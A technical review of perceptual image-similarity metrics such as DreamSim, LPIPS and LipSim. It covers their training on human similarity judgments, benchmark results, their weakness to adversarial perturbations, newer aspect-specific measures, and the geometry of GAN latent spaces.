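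The demonstration script in Fu and colleagues' code prints two distances, 0.424 and 0.34. Suppose these are the distances from a reference image to images A and B. If people chose B as more similar to the reference, the gap is 0.424 − 0.34 = 0.084, which exceeds the margin of 0.05, so the loss is zero. If they chose A, the gap is −0.084 and the loss is 0.05 + 0.084 = 0.134, so training adjusts the networks to move A closer to the reference and B farther away. If people chose B but the distances were 0.36 and 0.34, the ranking would be right, but the gap would be only 0.02. The loss would then be 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and training would still widen the gap.

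The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so adding 0.1 to both would leave it unchanged. The judgments are therefore evidence about which of two images is closer to a reference, but they give no direct evidence about what a distance of 0.3 means or whether 0.4 is twice as much change as 0.2. The matched random control produces triplets of the same form, with the unedited image as the reference and the targeted and random edits as the alternatives. The share of seeds on which the targeted edit is farther from the unedited image is therefore closer to what DreamSim was trained and tested for than the ratio of the two average distances.

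Fu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting the networks. The simpler one keeps the networks fixed and trains a small extra network, called an MLP head, to transform their embeddings. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes the layers inside the networks. A transformer layer multiplies its input by large matrices of learned weights. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction BA, multiplied by a fixed scale factor. If W is 768 × 768 and the rank is 16, the value Fu and colleagues used, B is 768 × 16 and A is 16 × 768, so training sets 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Across each network, LoRA trains about 0.67 percent as many parameters as the network has. Training so few parameters suits a small dataset in which each triplet contributes a single binary answer, and Fu and colleagues found that LoRA worked better than retraining all the weights.

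### Small angles and squared distances

Cosine distance has a property that is easy to overlook when comparing edits. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

D = 1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

and doubling the angle roughly quadruples the distance.

| Angle between embeddings | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0038 |
| 10° | 0.0152 |
| 20° | 0.0603 |
| 40° | 0.2340 |

In the invented example from the first section, the targeted edit at strength 10 gave a distance of 0.12 and the random edit gave 0.03. If those are cosine distances, the angles are about 28° and 14°, so the targeted edit turns the embedding about twice as far as the random one, although its distance is four times as large.

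Mean squared error has the same property because it also squares the differences. The extra circle directions of Skierś and colleagues had six to nine times the effect of the random ones in mean squared error, but only about 2.5 to 3 times in root-mean-square terms. The extra directions still had the larger effect at every strength, since taking a square root never changes which of two numbers is larger.

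The squaring also affects how a distance grows with the strength of an edit. Suppose a small edit of strength λ along a unit direction turns the embedding by an angle of sλ. The cosine distance is then about s²λ²/2, which starts out flat and curves upward. On a graph, the edit can seem to do nothing until it passes a threshold, even though the embedding has been turning at a constant rate all along. The slope of the distance at zero strength is zero for every direction, so it can't serve as a measure of sensitivity. The angle per unit of strength can:

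s ≈ arccos(1 − D) / λ

A simpler version for small distances is √(2D)/λ. If both embeddings have length one, √(2D) is also the straight-line distance between them.

Converting the distance to an angle only undoes the squaring. These experiments don't show that people see a 20° change as twice as large as a 10° one, so it is better to report both the distances and the angles.

### Agreement with people

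The main test counts how often a metric gives the smaller distance to the alternative that people chose. Guessing would score 50 percent. DISTS, in the table below, compares texture and structure in the feature maps of a convolutional network. For CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, the table gives the best version of each that Fu and colleagues tried.

| Metric | Agreement on NIGHTS test triplets (%) |
|---|---|
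| PSNR | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| DISTS | 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined, untuned | 90.8 |
| The same, with an MLP head | 93.4 |
| The same, tuned with LoRA (DreamSim) | 96.2 |

Pixel error and SSIM barely beat guessing. DreamSim's combination of models is already 20 points ahead of LPIPS before any tuning on NIGHTS, and LoRA tuning adds another 5.4 points. That smaller gain still matters because it cuts the share of wrong answers from 9.2 to 3.8 percent.

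DISTS is an image-quality metric built on a convolutional network, yet it scored higher than CLIP. LPIPS's low score therefore doesn't show that every metric of its generation fails on whole images.

Combining three networks also improved only slightly on the best single network. After LoRA tuning, OpenCLIP alone reached 95.5 percent, DINO 94.6 and CLIP 93.9. Fu and colleagues trained the full combination five times from different random starting points, and it scored between 95.1 and 96.3 percent, with an average of 95.9. The single-network versions run about three times faster, so they are a reasonable choice for a study that compares thousands of edited images.

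The test triplets are a random tenth of NIGHTS, so they share the training set's generator, prompt and voting procedure. To test DreamSim on other images, Fu and colleagues used each of five metrics to find the picture closest to a query in two collections. People then picked the best match from the five results, so chance is 20 percent. On ImageNet-R, which contains sketches, cartoons and other renditions of objects, they chose DreamSim's result 36.8 percent of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7 percent and DINO's 19.5 percent. On photographs from the COCO dataset, DreamSim led DINO by 33.6 to 28.1 percent. DreamSim also works on images that Stable Diffusion did not make, although its lead there is modest.

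### What the distance responds to

Fu and colleagues next removed one property at a time from the test images and counted how often DreamSim still ranked A and B in the same order. Mirroring the reference image changed the fewest rankings, while removing color, shading or structure changed more. Replacing the foreground object with random noise changed more rankings than replacing the background, although the object's outline remained visible in both cases.

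As Fu and colleagues note, these tests describe DreamSim, not human vision. They also test only how DreamSim ranks the two alternatives, and that ranking could stay the same if mirroring the reference increased its distance to both by about the same amount. The result therefore doesn't show that DreamSim assigns a small distance to a latent edit that turns a subject to face the other way.

A second analysis used 10,000 random triplets of photographs from COCO, a dataset with human-labeled regions. Fu and colleagues ranked the alternatives in each triplet by simple measures, such as the similarity of their color histograms or the share of the picture that each kind of object covers. They counted how often each metric gave the same ranking. Chance agreement would be 50 percent.

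| Agreement with a simple measure (%) | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | DISTS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the whole image | 58.4 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| Area of each kind of object | 58.7 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 53.8 |
| Area of each kind of background | 59.5 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
| Area covered by people | 55.3 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

DreamSim's judgments track color more closely than those of the two untuned vision models, but less closely than those of LPIPS and DISTS. Fu and colleagues conclude that DreamSim focuses heavily on foreground objects. The results support this in comparison with LPIPS, but DreamSim's lead over DINO is only 0.4 points, about the size of the sampling error. DreamSim's judgments also agree slightly more often with the areas covered by background categories than with the areas covered by objects. The noise experiment is better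 evidence that the foreground matters to DreamSim.

The same comparison on NIGHTS gave higher figures for color. Similarity in foreground color matched DreamSim's ranking 71.7 percent of the time, and similarity in background color matched it 65.4 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the shared category within each triplet, which makes appearance matter more to the ranking. Latent edits that keep the prompt and seed fixed usually keep the category the same too. If an edit turns a red car blue, much of the DreamSim distance may come from the color change.

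### Better on BAPPS, worse on THINGS

Whether DreamSim measures a change in meaning depends a good deal on how training changed its agreement with two other sets of human judgments: BAPPS, which covers distorted image patches, and THINGS, which covers how people relate different kinds of objects. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that THINGS collected 4.70 million responses from 12,340 participants, who saw pictures of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the odd one out. In a triplet such as an airplane, an elephant and a football, there is no correct choice, and people can differ.

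Tuning on NIGHTS raised agreement with BAPPS for CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINO and their combination. After LoRA tuning, OpenCLIP, DINO and the combination did about as well on BAPPS as LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on those judgments. Tuning also brought DreamSim's distances closer to people's quality ratings on two collections of distorted photographs. The rank correlation rose from 0.757 to 0.814 on TID2013 and from 0.812 to 0.868 on KADID-10k. LPIPS was still slightly ahead, at 0.838 and 0.883. Because DreamSim tracks image damage this closely, the damage from a large random edit will add to its distance.

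The same tuning lowered agreement on THINGS. Ghazanfari and colleagues later found a similar pattern with the CLIP version of DreamSim, which scored 4.7 points higher than plain CLIP on BAPPS but 9.9 points lower on an odd-one-out test built from object categories.

Fu and colleagues suggest that people making quick judgments attend to visible differences more than to an object's category. NIGHTS can't establish this, because all three images in a triplet come from the same category, so participants never had to choose between an image that looked like the reference and one that showed the same kind of thing. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded the networks for separating images by appearance and not for preserving the distances between categories. Fu and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that NIGHTS contains appearance similarity "by design".

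If one latent edit turns a husky into a wolf with the same pose and coloring, and another turns the husky's gray coat brown, the second may well have the larger DreamSim distance, even though only the first changes what the animal is. That order might be right for measuring how different the picture looks, but it is wrong for checking whether the picture still shows a dog, and CLIP's original embedding could be more useful for that.

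The tuned networks still retain some information about categories. Fu and colleagues used DreamSim to classify photographs by the labels of their nearest neighbors. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, its accuracy reached 30.9 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for OpenCLIP. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, it came within one or two percentage points of DINO.

The losses seem to fall mainly on categories that look alike. Sundaram and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS often lowered accuracy on datasets of flower species and pet breeds. But it improved counting, perhaps because many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects. Across six models and three datasets, the tuned version had the smaller counting error in 35 of 36 comparisons. A tuned metric should therefore detect a third apple added to a bowl more reliably than a spaniel replaced with a setter.

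### Subtle edits

The score of 96.2 percent comes from NIGHTS comparisons on which at least six people had already agreed, so the voters whose answers became the labels would score 100 percent. BAPPS includes comparisons on which people disagreed, and people score well below 100 percent there. Scores on the two datasets therefore can't be compared, and a metric with 96 percent agreement on NIGHTS could do much worse on comparisons that divide people.

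Slight latent edits are likely to produce comparisons that are hard to judge. If a targeted edit narrows a person's eyes a little and its random control shifts the curtains a little, viewers might split evenly on which picture is closer to the original. The ten rounds of voting would have removed such a triplet, so NIGHTS gives no evidence on whether DreamSim ranks the two edits as most people would, or whether a small gap between their distances is meaningful.

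The margin in the loss has a related effect, because training pushes for a gap of 0.05 between the two distances in a triplet. If both edits are within 0.05 of the original, their distances must differ by less than that. DreamSim might still rank such edits correctly. The JND check is some evidence that it can, since it used pairs that people sometimes took for identical. But workers saw each picture for only half a second and had to compare it with the next from memory, so a person looking at two edited portraits side by side would notice much more.

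Some small changes may be almost lost when DreamSim's software shrinks the picture before passing it to the networks. In a 512 × 512 photograph, the 32 × 32 pixel face from the earlier example shrinks to 14 × 14 pixels, which is smaller than one of the 16 × 16 patches into which the networks divide the picture. Cropping both images to the edited region before comparing them would enlarge the face, but the distance would then describe only the crop.

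Many studies of latent edits change a person's age, expression or glasses, but Fu and colleagues describe images containing people as outside DreamSim's domain. Their COCO analysis suggests that DreamSim does respond to the presence of people, but NIGHTS has too few faces to test whether it ranks two versions of the same face as a viewer would.

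## Later tests of DreamSim and newer similarity measures

DreamSim matched human judgments on 96.2 percent of the NIGHTS test triplets, but those triplets came from the same image generator and voting procedure as its training data. Researchers have since tested it on very different images, including some altered to cause errors. Some have also built measures that compare two images in one specified respect, such as pose or lighting.

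### Two crops of the same texture

Two patches of one lawn look like the same grass to a viewer, even though nearly every pixel differs. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) used this fact to compare metrics in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*. They took nine large photographs of textures, such as grass, pebbles and cloth, and cut 10,000 random crops from each. Three methods then generated 10,000 imitations of each texture. Two use Zhao and Simoncelli's own model, which describes a texture with 512 numbers. The third uses a 2015 model by Gatys and colleagues, which uses 176,640.

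They reasoned that a good metric should, on average, give two real crops a smaller distance than a real crop and an imitation. They measured 10,000 random pairs of each kind for every texture. Pairs of real crops had the smallest average distance for seven of the nine textures with DreamSim, four with DISTS, and none with LPIPS.

| Average distance | DreamSim, two real crops | DreamSim, closest imitation | LPIPS, two real crops | LPIPS, closest imitation |
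|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.288 | 0.272 |
| Marble | 0.143 | 0.172 | 0.342 | 0.325 |
| Cloth | 0.078 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| Rug | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Flower | 0.103 | 0.094 | 0.307 | 0.299 |

LPIPS compares images position by position, and the blades of grass in two crops don't line up, so its distance is about as large between two real crops as between a real crop and a fake one. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) describes a related problem with rendered views of a scene, where a slight difference in camera angle can produce LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR scores that don't match how people judge quality.

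The test is weaker because no one asked people to judge the pairs. The imitations may also have had an advantage. Each method's target was the average statistics of all 10,000 crops, so its imitations should look like typical crops. Under ordinary squared distance, a random point is on average twice as far from another random point as from the average of all the points. A metric could rank an imitation closer than a real crop for this reason alone, and it wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

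The choice of metric can change which method scores better. By DreamSim, statistics matching, the better of Zhao and Simoncelli's two methods, comes closer to the real crops than the Gatys model does on eight of the nine textures. By LPIPS, the Gatys model comes closer on five, statistics matching on three, and they tie on one.

The most useful number in the table for latent edits may be 0.198, the average DreamSim distance between two crops of the same grass. An edit that only redraws a lawn could produce a distance about that large without changing what the picture shows, at least if the lawn fills most of the frame. DreamSim is still sensitive to redrawn texture, though less so than LPIPS.

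Single pairs are also much less reliable than averages. For cloth, the distances vary widely from pair to pair. If they are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of real crops would be closer than a random crop and its best imitation only about 61 percent of the time. For grass, it would be about 80 percent. Comparing a targeted edit with a random one on only a few seeds is unreliable for the same reason.

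### Matching one person's ranking

NIGHTS labels record judgments that nearly everyone agrees on, whereas Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) studied individual rankings in *CLPIPS*. They gave each of 20 people ten target images and asked them to reproduce each target by rewriting a text prompt ten times. Each person then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target.

The ranking by LPIPS distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.432 with the human rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This roughly corresponds to LPIPS putting about 65 percent of pairs in the same order as the person who ranked them. Trinh and colleagues then tuned LPIPS on such rankings with a hinge loss much like DreamSim's, adjusting only the weights that combine the network's features. The correlation rose to 0.524, or about 68 percent of pairs.

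They also report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, which rose from 0.60 to 0.68. This is hardly separate evidence. When both raters hand out the same set of ranks and the number of ranked images is large, this version of the measure is approximately

ICC ≈ 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. Putting in 0.432 and 0.524 gives 0.60 and 0.69.

Trinh and colleagues call CLPIPS a personalized metric, but they trained one model on everyone's rankings together. The gain therefore comes from tuning to the task, and it is unknown how much tuning to one person would add. Some of the gain may also not carry over to new images. They describe the scored images as training data in one sentence and as test sets in the next, and they say in the limitations section that they did not test transfer to unseen images.

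The data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is personal taste, because each participant ranked images from their own prompts and no two people ranked the same set. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be close to the best possible or far below it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that LPIPS gives too much weight to texture and too little to content and style, and that tuning corrected this, but this is a guess because they didn't report which weights changed. They also didn't test DreamSim.

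### Small changes that fool a metric

Neural networks often respond strongly to tiny, carefully chosen changes in their input, called adversarial perturbations. Soon after DreamSim's release, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LipSim* that DreamSim has this problem. They altered only the reference image in NIGHTS test triplets. They used the network's gradients to search for changes that would reverse DreamSim's choice as often as possible, while keeping the norm of each change below a set limit.

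| Largest norm of the change | DreamSim (% agreement) | DreamSim's DINO version | LipSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 85.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.3 | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| 1.0 | 16.7 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 72.2 |

A change with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image with values from 0 to 1, shifts each value by about a third of one gray level on the 0–255 scale. No viewer would see this change, but it halves DreamSim's score. Combining three networks made DreamSim less robust here, since DINO alone was affected much less.

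In a second experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to move a single image's embedding as far as possible by changing the image, with the norm of the change limited to 1. Over 500 photographs, the DreamSim distance between the original and the altered copy averaged about 0.6, three times the distance between two crops of grass.

Their remedy, LipSim, is a network trained to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings and then tuned on NIGHTS. Each of its layers is built so that two inputs never end up farther apart than they started. Embeddings have length one, and it follows that

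|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖

for any change δ to image x. The distance can't jump when the picture barely moves. This guarantee cost more than ten points of agreement on unaltered images, and it is weaker than the table might suggest. For changes of norm up to 0.14, Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove that LipSim's choice would stay correct for at most about 66 percent of triplets.

Later work recovered most of that lost accuracy by giving up the proof of robustness. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, trained CLIP networks on images with the worst small perturbations an algorithm could find. One of their methods keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the original network's embedding of the clean image. This training raised agreement on NIGHTS before the networks had seen any NIGHTS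 data, for example from 87.2 to 90.6 percent. After tuning on NIGHTS, their most robust model scored 95.0 percent on clean images and 84.5 percent under attacks of norm 3, compared with 96.2 and 0.9 percent for DreamSim.

Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features with no visible meaning and leaves those that people also use, such as shape. The scores fit that explanation but don't test it.

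The attacks above probably matter little for a latent edit found without DreamSim, because neither a random vector nor an "older" direction is chosen to exploit a flaw in the metric. The risk is greater when a search selects directions because they maximize DreamSim distance, since it might find ones that add an invisible pattern to which DreamSim is sensitive. The generator may prevent this because it can't produce every pixel pattern, but the attacks altered pixels directly, so they don't settle the question. Recomputing the distances with a robust metric such as Croce and colleagues' would be an easy check.

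### Better at one task, worse at others

In 2024, Ghazanfari and colleagues found that tuning CLIP on NIGHTS made it better at judging damaged patches but worse at picking the odd one out by category. Their benchmark, UniSim-Bench, has seven tasks and 25 datasets, and its other results help show where performance fell. Those results are for a smaller DreamSim built on one CLIP network, because the full version has no matching text encoder.

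| Task (score in %) | CLIP | The same network tuned on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | 85.1 | 95.3 |
| PieAPP, a set of distorted photographs | 80.2 | 88.5 |
| Judging brightness, color, contrast and sharpness | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Choosing the image that fits a text | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Finding other photographs of the same landmark | 43.8 | 38.0 |

The landmark result is the most interesting one for edits. Tuning made the network worse at matching photographs of the same building taken from different angles or in different weather. A metric with that tendency would give a fairly large distance to an edit that shows the same object from a new viewpoint.

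Two of the text datasets come from image editing, and the tuned network did worse than the original CLIP on both, falling from 85.2 to 79.8 percent on one of them. Tuning changed the image embeddings but not the text embeddings, so the two are no longer as well aligned. The original CLIP is therefore the better choice for comparing an edited image with a written description.

Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem of generalizing to new ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues tuned the same CLIP network on four tasks to make UniSim. It did well on those four, though its 87.7 percent on NIGHTS was far below DreamSim's score. On three tasks left out of training, it averaged 56.3 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for plain CLIP. With a larger version, the average fell further, from 59.4 to 48.8 percent.

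Croce and colleagues found something similar when they used metrics to classify images as safe or unsafe by their nearest labeled neighbors. Tuning one of their robust networks on NIGHTS lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 78.4 percent on safe images and from 92.2 to 85.0 percent on unsafe ones, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The full DreamSim didn't show this weakness, scoring 88.6 percent on safe images and 95.6 percent on unsafe ones, among the best results in the test.

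### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so a researcher can ask it which of two images is more like a third. In the 2024 benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the same image as people on 91.3 percent of NIGHTS triplets, while a smaller version with half a billion parameters did so on 58.7 percent. On the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 33 percent, the larger model scored 61.0 percent, ten points below plain CLIP.

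High scores on NIGHTS should be interpreted carefully because the training data of some vision-language models includes it, as Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 study of named aspects of similarity. The visual-similarity part of BLINK, a popular test for these models, also comes from NIGHTS, so *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) removed near-duplicates of BLINK images before training a model on 1,000 NIGHTS triplets. The BLINK part used for testing has only 135 examples, so a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

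DreamSim and model judges can agree closely when their scores are averaged. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tests systems that continue an illustrated story and compares each generated picture with the real next page. Across 32 system configurations, the average DreamSim distance had a correlation of −0.910 with the average score from three model judges and −0.982 with CLIP similarity. The correlations are negative because a smaller distance means a better match.

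These correlations support using DreamSim to rank systems by their average scores, but they are weak evidence about its accuracy on single images. Averaging removes most of the disagreement over individual pictures, and including both poor and good systems will raise almost any such correlation. The judges were also models, which may miss the same differences as DreamSim and CLIP. If DreamSim and CLIP similarity correlate at −0.982, the two would have ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

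### Asking about one aspect at a time

If one edit changes a cow's color and another changes its pose, which edited image is closer to the original depends on what the person asking cares about, but DreamSim can give only one answer. To address this, Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgments by showing people three generated images and asking which was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped any question for which at least three chose "can't tell".

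They then trained a vision-language model, TPIPS, to give a similarity score for two images and a named aspect. The training turns pairwise scores into a prediction about the triplet. If images 2 and 3 are very similar, image 1 is probably the odd one out:

P(image 1 is odd) = exp(s₂₃/τ) / [exp(s₂₃/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₁₂/τ)]

Here s₂₃ is the similarity of images 2 and 3 in the named respect, and τ controls how sharply the prediction favors the highest score. For example, if s₂₃ is 0.9, the other two similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, and τ is 0.1, the probability that image 1 is odd is 94 percent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the split of people's votes.

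| Measure | Agreement with a random rater (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 |
| LPIPS | 46.2 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best untuned model tested | 58.4 |
| TPIPS | 64.7 |
| Two random raters with each other | 67.5 |

DreamSim's 50.5 percent is not comparable with its 96.2 percent on NIGHTS, because DreamSim gives the same answer whatever the question and so must get some questions wrong whenever color and pose point to different images. The bottom row is not an upper limit, because a model could beat it by always choosing the majority answer, as with the human score on BAPPS.

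Wang and colleagues also tested TPIPS on the output of 17 programs it had not seen in training, including image editors. This test is closer to the situation of a latent edit, since people compared two outputs with a reference. TPIPS fell 10.0 points short of the agreement between people, a much wider gap than on the original kind of triplet, but it still did better than the best untuned model, which fell 15.8 points short.

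In a video of a camera circling a teacup, overall similarity to the first frame mostly followed the camera angle and a burst of sunshine. The score for "number of cups" hardly moved, the score for "number of spoons" dropped when the spoon disappeared behind the cup, and the score for "cup handle position" changed a lot. Someone testing a latent edit could likewise score the intended attribute and the background separately. However, TPIPS is much slower than DreamSim, and the user has to name the aspects in advance, so an unexpected change could go unnoticed.

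### Equal distances for different kinds of change

A targeted edit and its random control often change different things. For example, one may add glasses while the other changes the wallpaper. Their distances are then comparable only if the metric measures both kinds of change on the same scale.

Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, tested this assumption for image damage. For distortions that people had rated about equally severe, they checked whether the distances for each type, such as blur or color shifts, had the same distribution as the distances for all types together. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For color distortions, it was 0.221 with LPIPS and 0.048 with their own metric, SUSS. SUSS had the smaller mismatch in six of eight groups, but for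 sharpness and contrast its mismatch was much larger, at 0.508 against 0.231.

SUSS predicts a probability distribution over small changes to an image that people would tolerate, and scores a second image by its probability under that distribution. Its scores are more consistent across types of distortion than those of LPIPS, but they agree less often with people's choices on BAPPS (64.3 percent for the best version of SUSS, against 68.7 percent for LPIPS). A metric can therefore rank images well without keeping a common scale across distortions, or the reverse. Seidler and colleagues designed SUSS to respond to distortions and not to changes of content, so it can't replace DreamSim for measuring changes in meaning. They didn't test DreamSim, but the same design would work for it. Researchers could collect edits that people rate as equally large, some to objects and some to textures or colors,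 and check whether DreamSim's distances match.

### Counting, relations, lettering, identity and style

Counting is one of the better-tested cases. Sundaram and colleagues found that tuning a network on NIGHTS usually helps it count, but even a measure built to isolate number doesn't fully succeed. When Wang and colleagues used TPIPS to compare pictures by number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to another picture of two ducks than to a picture of two other things. It still gave a much lower score to a picture with a different number of ducks. An edit that replaces two ducks with two geese might therefore register as a change in number.

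The evidence on relations between the parts of a picture comes from metrics related to DreamSim, not from DreamSim itself. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) studies pictures that share an underlying pattern but show different objects. On its test, LPIPS scored 4.56, DINO 5.14 and CLIP 5.91, while a model trained for the task scored 6.77. DreamSim builds on DINO and CLIP, so it would probably also score low. The test also doesn't cover simple spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a book.

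DreamSim is more likely to miss changes to lettering, though none of these studies measured this. Changing one letter on a shop sign can reverse its meaning while altering very few pixels, and small print may become illegible when the image is reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. The images in NIGHTS also come from an early version of Stable Diffusion, a model family that renders text badly, so the training triplets cannot have taught DreamSim much about legible words.

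The odd-one-out and landmark results show that the single-network version of DreamSim lost some ability to recognize when two pictures contain the same kind of thing or the same building. DreamSim may also underrate a change from one person's face to another's, but this is still a guess because neither NIGHTS nor these later tests contain enough faces to check.

DreamSim probably overstates how much a change of style alters an image's meaning. It responds to color and redrawn texture, so turning a photograph into a watercolor should produce a large distance even if every object stays in place. The studies above didn't isolate style, but a researcher could test this by generating the same scene in several styles and comparing the distances between those images with the distance to a different scene in the same style.

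## Edits in GAN latent spaces, measured with LPIPS

Two latent edits with the same norm can have very different effects on an image. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) compared 600 pairs of faces and found that, in one of StyleGAN's latent spaces, the distance between two latent codes (the lists of numbers that produce the images) did not track the perceptual distance between the faces. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) explain why steps of the same size can change an image by different amounts, and measure these differences in seven kinds of GAN. They used LPIPS, two years before DreamSim appeared, but the mathematics works for any smooth image distance.

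### From image distance to latent distance

Let G be the generator, z₀ a latent code and δ the vector that an edit adds to it. Wang and Ponce define the distance between two codes as the distance between the images they produce:

d(z₀, z₀ + δ) = D(G(z₀), G(z₀ + δ))

The norm of an edit δ measures how far the latent code moved, and the distance d between the images generated before and after the edit measures how much the image changed. When d is used as a distance between the two latent codes, mathematicians say it has been pulled back from the image space to the latent space.

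For a small edit, a Taylor expansion gives a simple approximation to d². The constant term is zero because an image is at distance zero from itself. The first-order term is zero too, because d² can't be negative and so has its minimum, where the slope is zero, at δ = 0. That leaves the second-order term:

d²(z₀, z₀ + δ) ≈ δᵀHδ

If the latent code has n numbers, H is half the n × n matrix of second derivatives of d². Wang and Ponce's first equation omits the factor of one half, and a later one includes it. Leaving it out doubles every value of H but doesn't change how directions compare.

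H also has a direct link to the generator's Jacobian. LPIPS compares the features that a network computes from two images. Write φ(z) for the full list of features of the image from code z, scaled as LPIPS scales them. LPIPS is then the squared length of φ(z₀ + δ) − φ(z₀). For a small edit this difference is about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ, so

LPIPS ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ, and therefore H = JᵀJ

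Here J maps small changes in the latent code to changes in the image's features, so it is the product of the feature network's Jacobian and the generator's. LPIPS is already a squared distance, so it replaces d² in the approximation. Doubling the size of a small edit therefore roughly quadruples its LPIPS score.

*JLD* (2026) gives a general form for feature distances that covers both LPIPS and DreamSim. Near a given image, the distance depends on the matrix AᵀQA, where A is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels and Q weights the features. LPIPS learns the weights in Q from human judgments, while DreamSim tunes the network, which changes A. The derivation applies to DreamSim with twice the cosine distance in place of the squared distance d².

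Wang and Ponce then measure how fast the image changes along a direction v:

α(v) = vᵀHv / vᵀv

Dividing by vᵀv removes the effect of the vector's length. The result, α(v) = ‖Jv‖² / ‖v‖², is the square of the sensitivity from the first section, so √α is the image distance per unit step.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in the latent space, and α along each one equals its eigenvalue λ. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J. Among small edits of a given norm, an edit along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes the image most under the chosen metric.

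### The expected effect of a random direction

Any unit vector v is a mixture of the n eigenvectors. If c₁ is the share of its squared length that lies along the first eigenvector, c₂ the share along the second, and so on, then the shares add up to one and

α(v) = c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + … + cₙλₙ

A random direction favors no eigenvector, so each share is 1/n on average. This gives the same average as in the first section, with eigenvalues in place of squared singular values:

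average of α = (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / n = tr(H) / n

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce derive the variance as well:

variance of α = 2/(n + 2) × variance of the eigenvalues

Random directions therefore differ from one another much less than the eigenvectors do, because each of them averages over the whole set.

Suppose a latent code has 256 numbers, and H has one eigenvalue of 1 and 255 of 0.0001. The average α of a random direction is then 1.0255/256, or about 0.004. LPIPS would be about 250 times as large for a step along the top eigenvector as for an average random step with the same norm, and the distance, which is the square root of LPIPS, would be about 16 times as large. This gap comes entirely from the uneven eigenvalues and doesn't depend on what the top direction means.

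The example also shows how unreliable a single random control can be. The standard deviation of α across random directions is about 0.0055, which is larger than the average. Nearly all of a random direction's effect comes from its small component along the top eigenvector, which varies a lot between draws. About half of random directions would have an α below 0.002, which is half the average. If the effect came equally from 20 eigenvalues instead of one, the standard deviation would fall to about 30 percent of the average.

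Wang and Ponce suggest that this averaging creates an "illusion of isotropy", in which the image seems to change at about the same rate in every latent direction. In BigGAN, the eigenvalues span more than six orders of magnitude, but the α of random directions has a standard deviation of less than one order of magnitude. Someone who tried only random directions would see the image change at a moderate, fairly steady rate and would have no reason to suspect that some directions change it much faster and others hardly at all.

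### How uneven the measured spectra are

Wang and Ponce sampled between 100 and 1,000 latent codes in each GAN and computed the eigenvalues of H at each one. In every GAN the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, and a few large ones dominated. They then counted how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 99 percent of the sum. If that number is k, the average α of the corresponding eigenvectors is about 0.99 × n/k times that of a random direction. The last column below gives this ratio.

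| Latent space | Size of the code (n) | Eigenvectors with 99% of the total (k) | Their average α relative to a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 25 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 9 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, z | 512 | 7 | 72 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, w | 512 | 153 | 3 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, z | 512 | 8 | 63 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, w | 512 | 23 | 22 |

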